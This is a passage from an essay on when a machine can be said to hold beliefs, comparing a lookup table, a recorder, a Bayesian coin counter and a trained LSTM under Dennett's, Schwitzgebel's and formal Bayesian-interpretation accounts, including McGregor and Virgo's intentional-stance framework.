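A machine can fail the test under a given map. If a faulty counter stayed in (3,2) after a head, its assigned distribution would remain Beta(3,2) when it should become Beta(4,2). But the test doesn't require the beliefs to be true. A counter whose inputs come from a constantly changing source can still be consistently interpreted as believing that they come from one fixed coin.

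### One counter, several readings

The counter has other consistent readings. Suppose the only hypotheses are a coin with a bias of 3/4 and a coin with a bias of 1/4, each equally likely at first. If k is the number of heads minus the number of tails, the probability of the heads-favouring coin is

3^k/(1 + 3^k).

In state (3,2), k is 1 and the probability is 3/4. Another head raises it to 9/10, as Bayes' rule requires. Virgo and colleagues interpret a machine that stores only k in this way, and they point out that the interpretation also applies to a machine that stores both counts, because the counts determine k.

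We can also read (α,β) as Beta(α+9, β+9), which amounts to a Beta(10,10) prior, or read every state of the counter as certainty that the coin is fair. Every machine has a trivial reading like the second one.

The condition covers only how states change, so it ignores the machine's predictions. If we also require the machine's output to equal P(s|y), the four readings come apart:

| Reading of state (3,2) | Probability of heads it implies |
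|---|---|
| The bias follows Beta(3,2) | 0.600 |
| The bias follows Beta(12,11) | 0.522 |
| The coin is the heads-favouring one with probability 3/4 | 0.625 |
| The coin is certainly fair | 0.500 |

The counter outputs 0.6, so of these readings only the first fits. But other readings fit too. In the earlier example with two factories, we can read the counter as also tracking which factory the coin came from, with probability α/(α+β) for factory B. This reading passes the update test and gives the right output in every state. The outputs narrow down the probabilities of future tosses but don't determine the choice of hidden variables.

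The update condition is especially weak for machines that never merge histories. If every history leads to its own state, we can assign each state the posterior that follows from its history, under any model and any prior. This is true of the recorder and the lookup table. If the "reservoir effect" is as strong as Mikulik and colleagues suspect, it is also true of an untrained LSTM within an episode. The trained network differs in that its outputs also fit those posteriors.

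Any network that maps onto the counter has a consistent reading, because we can map its state to the counts and then the counts to a Beta distribution. No map in the other direction is necessary. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, state explicitly that several machine states can share one belief. They extend the proposal to agents that act, by also requiring the actions to be optimal given the attributed beliefs and goal. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the full state of its environment.)

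Both papers require exact updating, which seriously limits how they apply to trained networks. An LSTM whose predictions are off by one percentage point has no exact reading with a uniform prior that also fits its outputs. If noise gave a finite machine even a one-in-a-billion chance of jumping from any state to any other after any input, its only consistent readings would assign the same belief to every state. Virgo and colleagues expect that similar conditions exist for approximate inference. Without such a condition, the proposal applies to idealised machines and only by analogy to real networks.

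### Attributing goals along with beliefs

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) develop an idea close to Dennett's that uses only behaviour. The mathematics is in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025). They describe an agent's beliefs and goal together as an imagined environment that sometimes produces a success signal the agent can't see. We may attribute this environment to the agent if the agent's behaviour maximises the probability of at least one success in it.

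This test excludes nothing, because for any deterministic behaviour we can imagine an environment where a single departure from it rules out success for ever, making that behaviour the only optimal one. A network with nonsensical outputs would therefore count as believing that it must produce exactly those outputs. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that such attributions will rarely be useful, and that their framework doesn't yet provide a way to judge which of the permitted ones are better. They haven't formalised Dennett's test of predictive gain.

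Their framework shows that beliefs inferred from actions can differ from an ordinary posterior. In one example, the agent's first step either succeeds and leads to environment X, with probability 0.9, or fails and leads to environment Y. The agent can't tell which has happened. Action A would bring success in X, and action B in Y. The agent needs only one success, so it should choose B, because A could help only if the first step had already succeeded. From that choice alone, we might conclude that the agent is sure it is in Y, but a Bayesian with the same evidence would assign X a probability of 0.9.

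McGregor and colleagues call the matching update rule "value-laden filtering", because it conditions on the assumption that the agent hasn't yet succeeded. They show that the rule can fail for agents with limited memory. Anyone who infers a bandit agent's beliefs from its choices could similarly misjudge what the agent is trying to maximise.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a related theorem in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* about any agent that keeps things within acceptable limits, such as a thermostat that holds a room between 19 °C and 25 °C. An observer can always interpret such an agent's states as beliefs about its environment that update with its inputs. These beliefs are sets of possibilities, not probabilities, and they may be trivial. The observer chooses the goal and the interpretation, but the patterns that make the interpretation possible are real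 features of the system. *True Believers* defends much the same view.

### Verdicts on the four machines

The accounts give these verdicts on the state after heads, tails, heads:

| Account | Lookup table | Recorder | Counter | Trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best prediction of behaviour (Dennett) | minimal belief | minimal belief | minimal belief | minimal belief |
| Cluster of dispositions (Schwitzgebel) | poor match | poor match | poor match | poor match |
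| Functional role within the task | has the role | has the role | has the role | roughly has the role |
| Consistent Bayesian reading | yes, for 20 tosses | yes | yes | approximately |
| Stored representation used in later steps | no, its 0.6 has no later effect | yes, but of the tosses | yes, of the counts | some evidence, of the counts |

Only the last row clearly distinguishes the machines. The other rows depend on the outputs, or on a map that the outputs already guarantee. For superficial accounts, then, behavioural equivalence gives nearly all the support that either kind of equivalence can give to the claim that an agent holds beliefs, and the remaining doubts are about behaviour outside the task.

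With an actual one-way map, researchers know where to look for a representation and what its parts might stand for. In the LSTM trained on a uniform prior, the map pointed to the two main directions of memory. The reverse map provides some evidence that the network uses those directions. Implanting states calculated from the counts made the predictions much worse, but the error of 0.030 per toss was still well below the error of about 0.135 from always predicting 1/2, so the implanted counts largely steered the predictions. The error was much larger with the Beta(1,5) prior, so the evidence that the network uses the directions is weaker in that case.

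Success in both directions would add that the network had discarded the order of the tosses.

### Is two-way simulation too strong a requirement?

Suppose a person sees a coin land heads, tails, heads. They come to believe that the coin slightly favours heads, and they also remember that the first toss was heads. Two-way simulation then fails because the counter doesn't record the order of the tosses, but the person still has a belief about the coin.

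An early version of functionalism had the same problem. It identified mental states with the states of an abstract machine, defined by its complete table of transitions. Block and Fodor objected in 1972 that this divides mental states too finely, since two people whose tables differed anywhere couldn't strictly share any state. Functionalists also generally accept that different physical states can play the same role. On that view, the recorder's three lists with two heads and a tail would be three ways of realising one state.

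A defender of two-way simulation might argue from economy that the counter has begun to form a belief and the recorder has not. The counter merges equivalent histories, so it has at least done something with its evidence by treating different sequences as equally informative. The recorder is like a box of old receipts, which contains enough information to work out someone's average spending but holds no belief about it.

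The argument is a good reason not to credit a bare record with beliefs, but it doesn't rule out beliefs in a system that also stores extra information. We could instead require that the system's choices depend on its history only through some part that matches the Bayesian state in both directions. The person could then keep any number of other memories. The predictive agent built by Kuo and colleagues nearly meets this condition in the two-armed bandit, where the matching part is its narrow bottleneck layer.

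Even so, the network recomputes that bottleneck from the recurrent layer at every step, just as the recorder recomputes its counts from the list before every prediction. To distinguish them, we would have to require the compact part to carry the belief from one step to the next, and it isn't clear that having a belief requires this. Schwitzgebel mentions that each of us seems to believe that there are fewer than 10 planets, fewer than 11, and so on without end. We can't have stored all of these beliefs separately, so a representationalist has to say that we work many of them out when we need them, and could say the same of a recorder that counts on demand.

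Two-way simulation does not guarantee belief either. The lookup table with its equivalent rows merged passes that test, but it still only returns answers that someone else calculated, so Block's objection applies to it as much as to the longer table.

### Is a one-way map too weak?

The Myhill–Nerode construction shows that any predictor that matches the Bayesian after every history has a one-way map from its states to the counts. The lookup table has such a map. So if matching behaviour isn't enough for belief, also requiring the map can't make it enough. This argument is valid, and the possible replies all require more than the existence of a map.

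One reply is to allow only simple maps, such as a linear function or a network trained on a few hundred episodes. A table with randomly numbered rows would then fail. Ease of decoding is relevant to whether a system holds beliefs because the system's own output layers, which are usually simple, also have to read its state. The restriction works only with a control, because simple maps sometimes recover nearly as much from untrained networks as from trained ones.

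A better reply appeals to how the agent uses the state. If a state is a belief about the coin, changing it should change the predictions to match. Changing part of the state is a better test than swapping all of it, because the lookup table passes when the whole state is swapped. Moving the table from the row for heads-tails-heads to the row for tails-heads-tails lowers its prediction from 0.6 to 0.4, and all its later predictions follow correctly. Adding 1 to the counter's first number raises its prediction to 0.667 and affects later predictions just as an extra head would, whereas changing one digit of a random row number sends the table to an unrelated row. Ehrlich and colleagues ran a partial test of this kind when they replaced one of a transformer's two beliefs, and their success is good evidence that that network, at least, isn't organised like the table.

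Reuse across tasks is an even stronger requirement. Simulation in either direction compares two machines on a fixed set of inputs and outputs, so it can't show what either would do with new payoffs. Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, distinguishes matching a posterior from being able to use it, and argues that correct posterior predictions alone don't establish belief. Wu draws on David Hume's observation that we can follow an inference within a supposition without believing the conclusion. A reader of a detective story may infer that the butler is probably guilty without believing that any butler committed a crime.

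The same doubt applies to language models. A model may read about a coin in a story and a coin on somebody's desk, and give heads a probability of 0.6 for both. If that probability plays the same role in both cases, it is hard to call it a belief in one and a supposition in the other. The difference can't arise for a small coin predictor, because it does nothing outside the task that a belief could affect.

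People also fail transfer tests and still have beliefs, so it seems more reasonable to treat reuse as a matter of degree, as Schwitzgebel's account does, than as an all-or-nothing condition.

The argument from weakness also applies only to predictors. An agent that only acts can play a bandit optimally without keeping the full posterior, so its behaviour doesn't guarantee that its internal state can be mapped to the Bayesian's belief state. Finding such a map could show that the agent tracks more than its choices require. But an unprocessed record of past pulls could be mapped to the belief state in the same way, which may be why training made so little difference to Mikulik and colleagues' map in the bandits.
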